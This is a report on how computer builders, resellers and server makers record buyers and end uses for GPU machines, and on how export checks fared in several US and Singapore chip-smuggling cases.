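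Puget Systems' terms contain an export clause but no end-use question. Under the clause, the buyer may not transfer the products to another country or person unless the US government approves or US law otherwise allows it. The clause refers to end users "herein identified", but the terms identify none. Puget seems to have copied the export-invoice statement from the EAR, because a BIS page header interrupts the sentence. The clause probably doesn't stop the Ohio company from selling its used workstation to another American firm, since US law generally allows that.

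Puget Systems' *International Policies* allow exports only to Canada and warn customers that diversion contrary to US law is prohibited. Puget therefore doesn't have to assess buyers in most countries. Sellers that ship more widely need a current list of restricted destinations. Uvation's *Export Compliance Policy*, which covers advanced chips and computers containing them, lists countries restricted from November 2023. The list doesn't include Brazil, Indonesia or Malaysia, where many sales now require a licence under BIS's November 2026 rule. A clerk relying on it could miss a licence requirement.

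BIZON's terms also pass on a restriction from Nvidia that is unrelated to exports. Customers may not use the software for Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards in a data center, except for blockchain processing. This limits where customers may run the cards, but doesn't require them to give BIZON an address.

### Dell's terms compared with the builders'

If the Ohio company bought a workstation from Dell instead, it would also make promises through standard terms. Dell's *Consumer Terms of Sale* describe a purchase as for the buyer's own use and not for resale, export or transfer. Dell's *Import/Export Compliance* page describes products as for the customer's own or internal use, but allows sales, leases and exports that comply with trade laws. The customer also promises that it isn't a target of sanctions or located in a sanctioned country.

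Buying a Dell machine through a reseller can bring further duties. The British reseller boxxe passes on conditions that require customers to keep accurate accounting records of the sale, use and licensing of Dell products. Depending on the risk, customers may also have to investigate third parties they deal with. Like xByte's form, these conditions leave the customer holding much of the evidence.

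The table compares the terms, forms and support pages. Its entries for Dell also draw on the quote and ownership-transfer form described earlier.

| Seller | What it asks for | Promise about export and resale | What can prompt further checks | Support or records after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIZON | Payment details in the buyer's name, US delivery address and, at its discretion, end-user details | Use and resale only within the United States | Buyer is a reseller, or payment details fail verification; a large order may require a bank transfer | Warranty service only in the United States |
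| Puget Systems | Payment details and a US or Canadian delivery address; no end-use question in its terms | No transfer to another country or person unless US law or officials allow it | Application for credit | Lifetime labour and technical support |
| Exxact | Machine configuration for a quote; order and serial numbers for repairs | None in its warranty and returns pages | Complex configurations can go to a solution architect | Three-year standard warranty, with indefinite phone and email support |
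| xByte Technologies | Legal name, address and signatory | No sales to China, embargoed countries or restricted parties; other resale must follow US law | Compliance inquiry | Customer must keep records of location and use |
| Dell | Customer number, contract, deal ID and billing party on a quote | Own use only for consumers; its general terms allow lawful resale and export | Bulk transfer of ownership, where the form has fields for intended use and military association | Support entitlement under the service tag |

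The builders publish some financial thresholds for cancellations and returns. Puget doesn't let customers cancel orders over $20,000 for convenience, and BIZON doesn't let them cancel or return orders over $5,000. The four-GPU workstation would probably exceed both limits. Neither the two companies' terms of sale nor xByte's form sets a price or number of machines at which staff must ask about the end use. A customer could therefore order ten workstations instead of one without automatically being asked anything more about their use.

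### Delivery

BIZON ships only to the American address on the order and requires an adult's signature. It won't reroute a shipment, let a carrier hold it for pickup, or deliver to a post office box or freight forwarder. These rules help prevent export. They also help prevent theft, because a thief using someone else's card may try to redirect the parcel after the payment clears.

A domestic address can belong to a company that sends goods abroad. USGoBuy, an Oregon package forwarder, served foreign customers who bought goods online, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Commerce Department Denies Export Privileges of Package Forwarding Company USGoBuy*. BIS imposed a three-year export ban on the company, saying it had continued to break the rules after a 2021 settlement over alleged violations. A seller that ships to such a forwarder would have a genuine American address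 on its waybill, but perhaps no record of the foreign user. BIZON prohibits forwarders, but its staff still have to recognise a forwarder's address.

Customers can also collect their machines from BIZON by appointment, and Puget's terms allow collection too. A collected machine has no carrier's waybill, so even if the order lists the Ohio company's address, the builder has no delivery record showing that the workstation arrived there.

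### The support call

Eight months later, one of the workstation's cards fails. If Exxact built the machine, the engineer follows the steps in Estes's *Warranty & Returns FAQ*, creating an account, opening a ticket with the system's serial number and describing the fault. Exxact also asks for the order number, which helps its staff find the original sale.

Exxact normally covers a system for three years from its shipping date, unless the original quote gives a different warranty. According to Estes's *Exxact Limited Hardware Warranty Overview*, the company won't cover products with missing or altered serial numbers. The owner therefore has a reason to leave the serial number intact, and that number connects the machine to its first buyer.

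Exxact tells customers to find the card's own number by removing the card and reading the manufacturer's sticker, because the number Nvidia's driver displays is not the one in Exxact's system. This suggests that Exxact records the sticker numbers when it builds or ships a machine. If so, it could trace a loose card back to a workstation and its buyer, but an investigator with only the number from the driver might find no match.

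The support ticket may give Exxact the name of someone who wasn't on the order, such as the robotics engineer who uses the workstation, but it doesn't prove where the machine is. Exxact learns more if it sends a replacement part, returns a repaired machine or makes a site visit. However, customers must request on-site warranty cover when they get the quote, and Exxact can decide to diagnose the fault remotely.

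A repair request could give Puget Systems or Exxact a foreign address for a workstation that has moved abroad. Puget will try to help an existing customer who pays for international shipping, and Exxact offers international returns. BIZON provides warranty service only in the United States, which may discourage exports but gives an owner abroad little reason to reveal where the machine is. Second-hand owners of Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop similarly have little reason to contact support, because the warranty covers only the original purchase.

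If the Ohio company exports the workstation, the company becomes responsible for the export records, and the builder may never receive copies. George Mason University, for example, tells its staff to keep emails describing the need for an export. Such emails could explain why a workstation was moved abroad without the builder's knowledge.

BIZON's and Puget's terms don't specify how long either company keeps its own customer files from the original domestic sale. BIZON's five-year requirement applies to resellers' records. Builders have a commercial reason to keep a buyer's name and the machine's serial number for the length of the warranty, and longer if they promise lifetime support. They have less reason to keep a buyer's early email about a robotics project once the machine works.

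### How well builders know their customers

A builder can learn more about a customer's project than a web store would. Someone at Puget Systems, for example, may have discussed camera data with the Ohio engineer, chosen the parts and later answered questions about the machine. A salesperson might also be suspicious of a caller who wanted four expensive cards but couldn't explain what software would use them.

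The builder may know only a purchasing contact. An engineer can get an instant quote from Exxact's configurator, a purchasing manager can place the order, and an outside technician can make the support call. BIZON accepts purchase orders from universities, where the person who signs may not work in the laboratory that will use the machine. Even if the builder talks with the engineer at length, the conversation helps an investigator only if someone writes it down.

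The published documents give more reason to trust a builder's knowledge of the workload than its knowledge of the end user. A builder that talks to its customers has a fair chance of noticing that a buyer doesn't understand the machine, but a much smaller chance of noticing that a competent engineer with a real company and a valid card is buying it for somebody else.

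## Servers sold inside the United States and then sent abroad

To a seller, an American buyer who secretly plans to export GPU servers can look much like the Ohio robotics company. The order has a domestic address, the payment clears, and the sale needs no export licence. If the buyer later ships the machines to China without a licence, the offence happens after the seller has closed the file. US prosecutors have brought several such cases since 2025. Most are still allegations, but one Texas buyer has pleaded guilty.

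### Janford Realtor and its supplier

In November 2025, federal agents arrested Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in Florida, Alabama and California. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the four had conspired since September 2023 to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Ho and Li controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that prosecutors call a front and that never took part in a real estate deal. Raymond allegedly supplied the GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama.

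Tom's Hardware identifies Raymond's company as Bitworks, an AI hardware distributor, and reports that it acquired the machines and chips lawfully before selling them to Janford. Fortune (2025) reports that prosecutors describe Raymond as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Bitworks' suppliers' records would therefore have shown an ordinary dealer with a plausible reason to buy more GPUs than it could use.

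Prosecutors allege that 400 A100 GPUs reached China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one containing ten HPE supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department doesn't give the number of H100s, but there would have been 80 if each supercomputer held eight.

The alleged lies mostly concern the exports. A Justice Department official accused the group of falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts and misleading US authorities, and prosecutors say the defendants lied about where the GPUs were going. The paperwork for the US sale could still have been accurate, because a Florida company did buy the GPUs.

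Press accounts differ on where the exports began. Courthouse News reports that Janford shipped the GPUs to Thailand and Malaysia, while Fortune describes a route that started in Alabama. If the GPUs went to Tampa first, the reseller's waybill would show only a Florida delivery. If they left directly from Alabama, the reseller's shipping records should contain a foreign address or a freight forwarder's name.

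The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. The equipment was probably worth more than that, although Tom's Hardware treats the sum as its value. The sum would come to less than $10,000 for each of the 400 A100s, with nothing left for the H200s and the HPE machines. Brodkin (2025), in *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*, reports nine wire transfers, with money from two Chinese companies going to Janford and the reseller.

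If a Chinese company paid the reseller directly for goods that a Florida company had ordered, the reseller's payment records contained a clear warning. BIZON's ban on third-party payments would have blocked such a transfer. But prosecutors allege that Raymond was part of the conspiracy and knew the exports needed licences. If so, he would have learned nothing new from a better payment check at his own company.

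Ho faces four counts of violating export law and nine of money laundering, while Raymond faces two export counts and seven money laundering counts. All four defendants also face conspiracy and smuggling charges. An indictment doesn't establish guilt, and in May 2026 Fortune (2026) still described the attempts to export the HPE machines and the H200s as alleged.

In a similar case in Texas, the buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Click2Houston (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company in Sugar Land, near Houston, and reports that the scheme involved falsified shipping documents.

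### ALX Solutions

Supermicro had more warning about ALX Solutions, because the Californian buyer told it that the chips were going abroad. In August 2025, the Justice Department charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, with using ALX to export Nvidia chips to China without licences. The Sun reports that they set up ALX in 2022, shortly after the United States introduced its controls on advanced chips.

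ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that the customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to a federal agent's affidavit reported in *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*. At the time, exporters generally needed no licence to send H100s to an ordinary local company in either country, so the declared customers made the orders look lawful. Investigators later couldn't confirm that those customers were real.

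One invoice from 2023 came to $28,453,855, several times the normal price of 200 H100s, so it presumably covered other goods as well. It was also a very large bill for ALX, which was founded the year before. Supermicro could have checked ALX's age in California's company register and asked the declared customers to confirm their orders and say where they planned to install the machines.

The agent also had evidence that ALX sent goods to freight forwarders and shipping firms in Malaysia and Singapore more than 20 times, and that it was paid by companies in China and Hong Kong, including one in China that sent $1 million in January 2024. Forwarders don't usually pay for the goods they carry, so it isn't suspicious in itself that the money came from elsewhere, but ALX had declared customers in Singapore and Japan.

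Supermicro probably couldn't see those payments, which went into ALX's bank account, and it may not have seen ALX's onward shipping papers either. But it had the names of the declared customers, so it could have checked ALX's story at the start of the sale. The agent could check the story using evidence from both the start and the end of the sale.

### EarthMade Computer

The largest of these cases involves a company whose stated business was selling computers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, 38, on October 1, 2026. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) identifies his company as EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, near Los Angeles.

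Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used EarthMade in 2023 and 2024 to buy restricted servers and send them through Malaysia and Singapore to China. They say the group submitted false documents that named permissible end users and destinations. Lui faces charges of smuggling, conspiracy to violate export law and conspiracy to launder money.

In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each, and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers, roughly as many as a 10-megawatt data center can run. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government.

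Between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies have little use for AI servers, so a bank or accountant who saw these payments had good reason to ask who the real customers were. The server manufacturer would normally have seen only the payments it received from EarthMade.

The Justice Department hasn't named that manufacturer. EarthMade's website offers many Supermicro-based servers, one Dell server and several Nvidia products, but this doesn't show who made the machines in the indictment. A supplier that looked up EarthMade would have found a computer reseller, a business that ordinarily buys computers. When Kovar's publication, CRN, phoned the company after the arrest, a recording asked callers to leave a message for "Greg". Many honest small firms have a similar answering machine, but a supplier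 might still have wondered how such a small office could find customers for millions of dollars' worth of servers.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A company controlled by a Chinese parent can also buy advanced chips in the United States under its own name. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), an investigation published on November 25, describes two such buyers, RiCloud AI and Aivres. The US government has accused neither of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

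RiCloud is a data center company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the stock market in Hong Kong. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and later a preferred cloud partner. Preferred partners get priority access to chips, software and technical support. CBS also found that Yuxing's chief executive holds a degree from a university run by the Chinese military.

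Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings, so they don't show that a Shenzhen company controls the buyer. Someone who knew RiCloud's name could find this out more easily, because a listed parent has to publish accounts and usually names its subsidiaries.

CBS also questioned RiCloud's choice of customers. Faisal describes a $120 million agreement to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer. In its own announcement, Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) calls the deal a nonbinding letter of intent, dated January 15, and gives the $120 million as an estimate. The quantity also depended on final configuration, availability and commercial confirmation, according to w.media (2026). The letter shows that the companies discussed a lease, but not that any server left RiCloud.

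A supplier could still have asked where Agencia, a whisky importer, would put 300 servers, which would draw at least three megawatts. Agencia's statement that it was considering a move into AI computing and data centers would have partly answered the question. The supplier could then have asked for the data center's address and confirmation of its power supply.

Aivres is older and exports much more. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, which the US government blacklisted in March 2023. Aivres changed its name after that, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). The blacklisting doesn't cover Aivres, and Nvidia lists it as an "elite" partner, its highest tier.

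The New York Times analysed trade records and found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about $3 billion of this. Kommersant names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani in Malaysia, which provide cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

These facts don't show a violation. The licence requirement based on a buyer's headquarters applies only outside the United States, so Nvidia and its partners could lawfully sell to both Californian companies. But if RiCloud moved its servers to its own data center in Malaysia, it would probably need a licence because its parent is in Shenzhen.

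Aivres exported its servers before BIS added Malaysia to the countries that require a licence. At the time, an exporter could generally send Blackwell servers to a Malaysian cloud company without one, unless the headquarters requirement applied or the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Renting computing power to Alibaba wasn't an export. The whole $3 billion trade could therefore have been legal even if Chinese companies did most of the computing. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, the customer, evaded export restrictions to obtain chips for use by China, but Aivres could have sold to it in good faith.

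New orders of this kind have faced much tighter rules since November 2026. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Sellers have also told neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs) that they won't supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). Sellers who apply that policy will need to know who rents from a buyer as well as who owns it.

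### What suppliers could have checked

The public accounts don't include the suppliers' complete customer files, so the second column of this table is partly inferred from the transactions. Power estimates assume 10 kilowatts for each eight-GPU server.

| Buyer and status | What the supplier probably had on file | What it could have checked | What exposed the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor; alleged front company | Order from a Florida company, and possibly payments from China | Line of business, and whether its premises had about 100 kilowatts for the ten HPE machines | Law enforcement stopped two exports; the original lead isn't public |
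| ALX Solutions; alleged illegal exports | Orders naming customers in Singapore and Japan | Company age, and whether the customers existed and had a site for the machines | Unconfirmed customers, shipments to forwarders and payments from China |
| EarthMade Computer; alleged illegal exports | A reseller's orders, including one for 27 servers | Name and ownership of the end user, and whether its site had 270 kilowatts | Evidence includes a co-conspirator's statement to a Malaysian official and payments from shipping companies |
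| RiCloud AI; no US accusation | Partner application and San Jose address | Company age, parent company, tenants and data center capacity | CBS News' review of corporate filings and business relationships |
| Aivres; no US accusation | Partner file, perhaps partly under the name Inspur | Parent company, and the ownership and tenants of its foreign customers | Journalists' analysis of trade and corporate records |

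A web search or phone call might have been enough to question Janford's order. A real estate company might use a workstation to render buildings, but ten supercomputers are much harder to explain. However, this check only works if the front company is carelessly chosen. If Ho and Li had named theirs Janford Data and put up a website about machine learning, a clerk checking its line of business would probably have approved the order.

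Company age is weaker evidence. ALX and RiCloud were both new, but so are many companies that buy AI servers for honest reasons. A supplier could reasonably ask a young company for more documents on a large order rather than refuse it. BIS's 2025 guidance listed a customer's lack of early chip purchases as a red flag, but BIS published the guidance after Supermicro's sales to ALX.

Ownership records would have helped most with the two companies that the government hasn't accused of anything. A supplier that traced RiCloud to Shenzhen would have learned who might control the servers, but this would not have been a reason under US export law to cancel a domestic sale. The supplier could still have kept the parent's name on file and asked to be told before any server left the country. The published accounts of Janford, ALX and EarthMade don't mention a Chinese parent company that an ownership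 search would have found.

A power check is harder to pass with a false statement because someone has to show a building with enough electricity and cooling for the servers. The check works badly for a reseller, which needs only a warehouse, so the supplier has to ask about the end user's building instead.

### The reseller as a weak point

A reseller often knows the end user better than the manufacturer does, but that doesn't protect the manufacturer if the reseller is part of the scheme. Prosecutors allege this about Raymond, who supplied the front company, and about Lui, whose company bought the servers.

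The manufacturer's checks on the reseller may not help either. A reseller that sells every machine to a smuggler could still have a good credit record and a valid resale certificate. If its orders grew, the manufacturer's sales staff might be reluctant to ask why, because the reseller would be a more valuable customer.

Deal registration could close part of this gap. If Bitworks had registered its order for the ten HPE machines under Janford's real name, HPE or a distributor could have noticed that the end user was a realtor. But a dishonest reseller could name a respectable university instead, or skip the registration and pay the ordinary price. The manufacturer would have to contact the named end user itself, using a phone number it had found independently of the reseller.

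Resellers can fairly object that such calls could lose them customers to the manufacturer, and that they sometimes buy machines for stock, before they have a customer for them. Calling every buyer of a single workstation would also cost a lot and catch very little. These objections are much weaker for an order like EarthMade's 27 servers. Even a site visit costing several thousand dollars would add only about 0.1% to a $7.6 million order, and the manufacturer could send an independent auditor with no interest in taking the customer. For machines held in stock, the manufacturer could require the reseller to supply the end user's name before the machines leave the warehouse.

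It isn't clear whether any supplier alerted the authorities in these cases. An FBI official announcing Lui's arrest thanked private-sector partners for their help but didn't name them. They could have been manufacturers, banks or shipping companies, and they may only have handed over records after the investigation began.

Asking a buyer who will use the servers can help investigators even if the answer is false. ALX told Supermicro that its customers were in Singapore and Japan, which gave the federal agent a claim to compare with the shipments and payments. If a supplier never asks, its file on a domestic buyer may give investigators little more than an American company's name and address.

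## A $170 million Thai order that was never completed

ALX's answers about its customers helped investigators only after the chips had left the United States. In another case, questions about the end user seem to have stopped a much larger sale before anything shipped. In October 2023, a man acting in a Thai company's name ordered 750 servers from a Californian manufacturer for about $170 million. The sale began to fail three months later, when the manufacturer's staff checked who was on an email thread.

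The U.S. Department of Justice announced the case in March 2026 in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Prosecutors allege that Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong began conspiring around May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them through Thailand to China. No court has tested these allegations.

The Justice Department names neither the manufacturer nor the chip maker. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the manufacturer is probably Supermicro, because a model number on a redacted purchase order matches one of Supermicro's eight-GPU servers. Nvidia all but confirmed that it was the chip maker by telling CRN that the case showed its due diligence works well. Prosecutors haven't accused Supermicro of wrongdoing in this case.

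### The order and the certificate

English ran a Georgia company that called itself a distributor and value-added reseller. In a message to the other two, he worried about losing his partnership with the manufacturer, which suggests it already knew him as a dealer.

A supplier had apparently asked about his business before the order. In June 2023, Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, customers and revenue, and pointed to the website and earnings reports of CDW, a large American reseller. English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." The Justice Department doesn't say who "they" were or whether anyone received invented documents. If someone did, the documents didn't prevent the October order.

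Of the 750 servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers weren't going to China or any other country under heightened export requirements. At the time, an exporter generally needed no licence to send such servers to a Thai company without a Chinese parent, so the sale would have been lawful if the certificate had been true.

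It is unclear from the published account whether the certificate also covered where the servers would run. At eight GPUs each, the 600 restricted servers alone would have needed a site with about six megawatts of power.

CRN also describes a purchase order dated December 29, 2023, for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. It was probably part of the October order. At that price, the 600 restricted servers would cost about $160 million, leaving roughly $68,000 for each of the other 150, a plausible price for less powerful machines.

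### A deposit before the review

In January 2024, English transferred more than $20 million to the manufacturer as part payment. That was about 12% of the full order, or a third of the December purchase order. The manufacturer hadn't finished its compliance review.

Sellers have ordinary reasons to take a deposit on servers this expensive. The manufacturer has to commit scarce GPUs to the order, and a customer who backs out may leave it with machines it must resell. But a seller that already holds $20 million has a strong reason to hope the review goes well. It could reduce that pressure by checking the end user before taking the deposit, or by having a third party hold the money until the check is complete.

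When English paid, the manufacturer could also have asked for the Thai company's own order and evidence that it had paid him. His payment wasn't suspicious in itself, since an American distributor may well pay a manufacturer for goods that it plans to resell abroad. It isn't clear from the public account where English got the money or whether anyone asked.

### The email list

In an email discussion of the coming review, English asked the manufacturer to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The manufacturer replied on January 26, according to CRN. It pointed out that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. It also told English that US companies couldn't sell to businesses or end users headquartered in China.

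Neither doubt would have come from an invoice or a credit check. A company spending $170 million on servers would normally have someone asking about delivery dates, power and warranty cover, but this one wasn't included on the emails about its own order. Zheng's line of business also gave reason for doubt. CRN reports that, according to the charging document, his Hong Kong company supposedly offered fitness electronics with sensors and wireless technology.

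The email list didn't prove diversion, because it could have had an innocent explanation. Kelly's New York company advised foreign start-ups, and people like him sometimes introduce a buyer to a seller for a commission. Hong Kong firms also do plenty of legitimate business in Thailand. But the list gave the manufacturer a good reason to insist on speaking to the Thai company directly.

### Nvidia's failed check

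In early February, the chip maker reviewed the order and tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice doesn't describe the attempt. The Thai company may not have answered, may not have known about the order, or may have had no site to show.

CRN reports that the manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the money because the chip maker's employees expressed suspicions about the sale. The manufacturer had noticed the Chinese connection first but, in CRN's account, did not stop the order until then.

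Nvidia presumably looked at this order because 600 eight-GPU servers need 4,800 of its chips. It would be much less likely to look at an order for one server.

### Did the certificate or the questions stop the sale?

The certificate doesn't seem to have slowed the order. English signed it in October, and the manufacturer later accepted his deposit. If the allegations are true, the certificate was false when he signed it, but nobody could have learned that by reading it. Doubts arose when the manufacturer looked into the people involved and the chip maker tried to find the end user.

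The certificate is still useful to prosecutors, who can compare it with the defendants' messages, including one from July 2023 in which Zheng discussed what the chips were worth in China. The Justice Department argues that this message shows all three men knew where the servers would end up. Discussing a market price is fairly weak evidence on its own, since an electronics trader might follow prices in many countries. A draft that Kelly sent Zheng in March 2024 is stronger evidence, because it mentioned customers in China and a search for partners who could act as a "pass through" for them.

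English had also told the others that he wanted written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. He seems to have asked his partners for much the same assurance he gave the manufacturer. A defence lawyer could cite the message as a sign that English meant to obey the law, but a prosecutor could answer that he already suspected something.

The manufacturer was lucky as well as careful. If English hadn't asked it to add Zheng and Kelly, its staff might have seen only an American distributor and the name of a Thai company. Its attempt to verify the end user is a better model for other sellers because it doesn't depend on the buyer making a mistake.

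Nvidia's claim that its due diligence works well is reasonable for this order but harder to accept for the supply chain as a whole. If CRN has identified the manufacturer correctly, Supermicro was questioning English's order during the same months that it was selling H100s to ALX for declared customers that investigators later couldn't confirm.

### The second order

In April 2024, English tried again with the same manufacturer, this time in the name of a second Thai company. He signed an End User Certification that named the company as the end user. The Justice Department says he sought 500 servers with a restricted chip, but CRN gives the quantity as 500 H100 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, 500 GPUs would fill about 63 servers, and 500 servers would hold 4,000 GPUs.

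The second deal failed too, but neither the Justice Department nor CRN explains why. In its statement, Nvidia refers to "several efforts" to get past its checks but doesn't say what happened to each one.

English returned less than three months after the manufacturer had questioned him about China. A seller that files a failed order only under the end user's name would have treated the second Thai company as new. A seller that also files the order under the name of the person who placed it can find the earlier emails in seconds. It isn't public whether the manufacturer made this connection.

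One drawback of the manufacturer's January reply was that it told English exactly what had looked wrong. Customers need that information to clear up a misunderstanding, but a dishonest one can use it to prepare a better story. The published messages don't show that English's group did this. A seller can limit the risk by contacting the end user independently before it explains its suspicions.

### Refused orders as a record

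A failed sale leaves fewer records than a completed one. If no machine ships, there is no packing list, waybill, customs declaration or support entitlement, and the emails, certificates and payment records may be all that remain. The table lists who could have known about English's orders by mid-2024. The entries for banks, customs and other sellers are inferences from how such sales work.

| Who | What they could have known |
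|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Both orders, both certificates, the deposit and the emails |
| The chip maker | Its failed attempt to verify the first Thai end user |
| English's bank | A transfer of more than $20 million and its refund |
| US customs | Nothing from an export declaration, because nothing shipped |
| BIS | Emails about the first order, from an anonymous tip |
| Other manufacturers and resellers | Probably nothing, unless English had approached them too |

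Under the EAR, a seller with an unresolved red flag could just drop the sale, so the manufacturer had no general duty to tell BIS about it. Proposals to make sellers report suspected diversion would change that. According to CRN, BIS learned of English's plans in early 2024 from an anonymous email with screenshots of his correspondence with Zheng and others. The public account doesn't identify the sender or show whether the manufacturer or Nvidia also contacted BIS.

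Other sellers had no obvious way to find out about the failed order. If English had taken the same Thai company to Dell or HPE in March 2024, their staff could have searched the US restricted-party lists and found nothing about it. Nvidia was better placed to notice, since all these manufacturers need its chips. It could have recognised the end user from its own February check if it had kept the result and the new order was large enough for it to review.

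When a company refuses a customer and tells nobody, the customer can try someone else. Export Compliance Daily (2022) describes a case in which, according to BIS, a group bought a $14,000 spectrum analyzer, which measures radio signals, from a Florida company and asked a Hong Kong freight forwarder to send it to Russia. The forwarder refused because of the sanctions. A member of the group then allegedly had another person ship the analyzer from New Hampshire to Hamburg, and it eventually reached Russia.

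BIS described that refusal in a temporary denial order, which bars the people it names from taking part in exports. Other sellers can read such an order and turn those people away. But BIS can issue one only after it learns what they did, which may be long after the first company refused them.

Sellers could share their own list of refused customers, but this could harm innocent companies. Prosecutors say the three men used the names of Thai companies as supposed buyers, and it isn't clear from the public account whether anyone at those companies agreed. A list with only the Thai names could lead suppliers to refuse an honest company while missing the man who placed both orders. The shared list would need to include who placed the order and why it was refused, and companies would need a way to correct mistakes.

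BIS would be more likely to see an order like English's under its November 2026 rule, which added Thailand to the destinations that require a license. The exemption for US-headquartered companies depends on who receives or uses the chips, as Morrison Foerster explains, so English's Georgia company wouldn't have qualified just by ordering for a Thai end user. The exporter would have had to name the Thai company in a license application, so officials could have checked it before anything shipped. But BIS might still not learn of an order if the seller became suspicious and dropped it before applying.

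A seller also has to keep the file long enough for someone to use it. English's first order had a signed certificate and a $20 million deposit. That took it well beyond the kind of rejected inquiry that the EAR's recordkeeping rules usually leave out, so the manufacturer probably had to keep the file. A reseller that refuses a suspicious caller on the phone may have no such duty and may never write down the caller's name.

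### From the tip to the charges

On February 13, 2026, border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport as he returned from Rome and took his laptop and phone. The phone contained the three men's group chat, titled "GPU Partnership". The criminal complaints followed on March 20 in the Northern District of Georgia, about two years after the tip.

The timing suggests that the phone mattered a great deal, although the public account doesn't explain the delay. The manufacturer's emails could show that the order looked strange, but the messages were much better evidence of what the men intended. In one, Zheng told Kelly not to mention China to potential partners because it would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng replied nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

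All three face charges of conspiring to smuggle goods and violate export controls. Prosecutors can charge conspiracy even though the manufacturer never shipped the servers, so records of a failed sale can still matter in court. Officers arrested Zheng on March 22, and the government asked the court to hold him without bail until trial. Kelly and English surrendered on March 25.

The Justice Department describes the charging documents as criminal complaints, although CRN calls them indictments. A complaint is an earlier step that doesn't require a grand jury's approval. No later indictment, plea or trial date appears to have become public by early December 2026, and all three men are presumed innocent.

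## False end-user statements to Dell and Supermicro in Singapore

The manufacturer in English's case did not supply the servers because it doubted his story. In Singapore, prosecutors allege that Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus received false assurances about the end user between November 2023 and February 2025 and sold the servers. No court has tested these allegations. Officials traced servers to Malaysia but haven't said where they ended up.

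### From an anonymous tip to six companies

The investigation began with an anonymous tip, which didn't come from the United States or any other government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) reported that 22 people and companies were under investigation.

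Prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming with fraud the next day. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reports that Wei was chief executive of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company, and Woon was its chief operating officer. Wei and Woon allegedly conspired to defraud Dell and Supermicro. Li allegedly defrauded Supermicro through a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life.

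In March 2025, prosecutors valued the transactions at US$390 million. According to Devaraj's *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (2025), this included about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li. Wei's lawyer asked to see proof of his client's share, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). US$390 million would buy more than 1,400 eight-GPU servers at about $270,000 each, which is close to the price in the EarthMade and English cases.

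A year later, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, chief financial officer of the sister company Aperia International. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) accuses her of conspiring with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user.

In July 2026, the Singapore Police Force added Asus to the list of deceived suppliers and announced charges against Luxuriate Your Life and three Aperia companies (*Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). Police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, into which Wei had allegedly put S$38 million of criminal proceeds.

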